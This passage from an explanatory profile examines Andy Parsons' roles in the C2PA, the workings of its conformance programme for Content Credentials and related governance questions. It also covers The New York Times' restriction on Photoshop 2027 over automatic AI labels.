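Parsons has represented Adobe on the Steering Committee since at least 2022. He also co-chairs the Conformance Task Force, according to a 2025 biography from the events company Informa and a 2026 one from NAB Show.

His co-chairs in the second role are Yogesh Deshpande of Arm and Sherif Hanna of Google, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, a post evidently written by Parsons. The group met weekly for more than a year to work on security levels, testing and guidance for companies that wanted to take part. The programme had a soft launch in June 2025 at a summit at Cornell Tech in New York. C2PA dates the launch to late 2025, perhaps because it doesn't count the soft launch.

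### Why a standard needs a conformance programme

Anyone can use the specification, so the C2PA cannot stop people from building bad products with it. Scott Perry, who helped design the programme, said that once a specification is out, "you can't control the use of the specification" (Trust over IP, *EGWG 2025-05-15*, 2025, notes from a meeting on digital trust).

A valid signature shows that somebody with the right key signed the file, but not that the software recorded the edits correctly or that its maker kept the key safe. A forger who steals a key, or tricks a badly designed camera into signing a fake, doesn't need to break any cryptography. The conformance programme is mainly useful against such forgers. C2PA's *FAQs* says that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which is infeasible, but this is true of a forger who doesn't have a key.

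The programme covers products that create Content Credentials, products that read them, and the certificate authorities that issue signing certificates. Suppose a company has written a photo editor and wants other people's software to trust its signatures. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* and SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from a company that sells the certificates, describe roughly these steps:

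1. The company fills in a form to express interest and signs a legal agreement with the C2PA.
2. It supplies documents and diagrams as evidence that the editor writes manifests correctly and follows the rules on certificates.
3. It explains the editor's security: how the software generates its signing keys, where it stores them, and what would stop somebody from misusing them.
4. The programme's staff raise questions. If the editor passes, the C2PA issues a conformance letter and adds the editor to a public list of conforming products.
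5. The company takes the letter to an approved certificate authority, which checks the company's identity and the product before issuing a certificate.

The editor can now sign files in a way that other conforming software will recognise. A product that only reads Content Credentials must show that it checks files correctly, but it doesn't need a signing certificate.

Each certificate lists one of two assurance levels. A higher level means more confidence that what a product signs reflects how its makers intended it to behave. According to SSL.com, Level 2 requires the product to protect its keys with hardware and supply fresh evidence of its security. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2. A certificate's level can be lower than the product's maximum, because the C2PA rates the design as a whole while each certificate goes to a particular copy.

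The legal agreement and the security paperwork may well be bigger obstacles for a small developer than cost. The certificate authorities set their own fees, and SSL.com offers one Level 1 certificate free for a year.

The programme also replaces the C2PA's interim list of certificates that its Verify site would accept. The C2PA scheduled a freeze of that list for 1 January 2026, after which nobody could add to it. Pictures signed under the old system remain valid under the old rules, but makers of checking software can decide whether to honour the old list. Two programs could therefore give different results for the same photograph from an older camera while both following the rules.

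One worry is how much power this gives to whoever controls the list. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, examined the C2PA's trust model but not the conformance programme. It points out that missing C2PA metadata can count against a file. If readers come to distrust unsigned pictures, makers of cameras and software will in practice need the C2PA's approval, even though the standard is free to use. I can't see an easy way around this, since readers would learn very little from a list that included every product.

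### Does Parsons "oversee" Content Credentials?

Parsons is not in charge of the Content Credentials standard, although NAB Show's biography, taken literally, implies that he is. It says he "oversees the development and widespread adoption of Content Credentials" as part of his leadership role in the C2PA.

None of the C2PA, IPTC or Sony sources cited here names Parsons as chair of the C2PA. IPTC named Dan Dzuban of Sony as chair of the Steering Committee at an event in April 2026, and C2PA named Clement Wolf as chair that July. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes the company as co-chair as of December 2026. Either Wolf and a Sony representative share the post, or these are two different posts.

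Parsons does not lead the C2PA's technical work either. His Adobe colleague Leonard Rosenthol chaired the Technical Working Group in 2022. In *Copyright and Tech Paper Trail* (2025), Rosenthol still described himself as chair, though of the C2PA itself, which was probably shorthand for the working group. Adobe's 2026 slides show that the company still chairs the group.

Parsons' most direct responsibility in the C2PA is for conformance, where he is one of the task force's three co-chairs. The C2PA's Administering Authority, rather than the task force, vets the products. "Oversees" fairly describes his work on Content Credentials at Adobe, but CEPIC's statement that he "plays a key role in developing global standards" more accurately describes his work in the C2PA.

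### Representing one company in a shared standard

Parsons and his co-chairs help to set rules that their own employers' products may have to meet. Google's phone was the first device to reach the top level of a programme that a Google employee co-chairs. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because companies that help write requirements learn of them early and are also the most likely to have engineers already working on the problem. But these ties mean the programme's credibility depends on outsiders being able to check it. The C2PA helps by publishing the requirements and the list of conforming products, and rival companies on the committee have good reason to watch one another.

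Having companies write the rules has practical advantages. People who ship software to millions of customers know which security requirements are realistic, and a standard that Adobe, Google and Sony refused to implement would be of little use.

Adobe's commercial interests are harder to separate from Parsons' C2PA roles. Adobe's slides list the Steering Committee seat and the working group chair under "Adobe's role", then present the company's part in developing the standard as a reason to buy from Adobe. Parsons shared the webinar's final session with Ray Lansigan, who represents the advertising group Publicis on the same Steering Committee. This is normal marketing, and Adobe has done much of the work on the standard. Still, when Parsons says the world should settle on one standard, he is also speaking for a company that sells products based on it.

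### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

The New York Times was one of the CAI's launch partners, and Parsons' biographies still list it as a member. In November 2026, the newspaper told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignment.

Meaghan Looram, director of photography at The Times, and Josh Haner, a deputy in the photo department, gave the instruction, according to *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026). It covers release 28.0.0 and every later update, at least for now. The Times allows only minimal colour adjustments to its news photographs, so labelling one as AI-generated could badly mislead readers.

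Adobe says the law requires the labels, which are separate from the optional Content Credentials that record a picture's editing history, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*. Adobe adds a label only when someone uses a generative tool. The label can include the app and the AI model, when the user applied the model, and whether AI generated the whole picture or modified part of it.

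On this account, a photographer who avoids generative tools has nothing to worry about, but The Verge found that it isn't always clear which features in Adobe's apps use AI. Photoshop's familiar Remove tool, for example, can now find and erase an object's shadows and reflections along with the object. Going back to Photoshop 2026 may not help much, since its generative tools may write labels too.

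The photographers need to know what a tool will record before they click on it. Conformance would not solve this problem, because it tests whether a product signs what its makers intended, and Photoshop seems to be doing that here.

Foley (2026) raised the possibility of an off switch for AI in *After the NYT Photoshop ban, there's an obvious way for Adobe*. Adobe could offer one without breaking the labelling laws, because a picture edited without generative tools doesn't need a label. It already advertises something similar to large customers in the slides from Parsons' webinar, which mention controls over whether individual employees can use generative features. A freelancer has no employer to set such controls, so Adobe would have to put the switch in Photoshop itself.

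Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions about the instruction by 24 November, and Parsons does not appear to have commented on it publicly.
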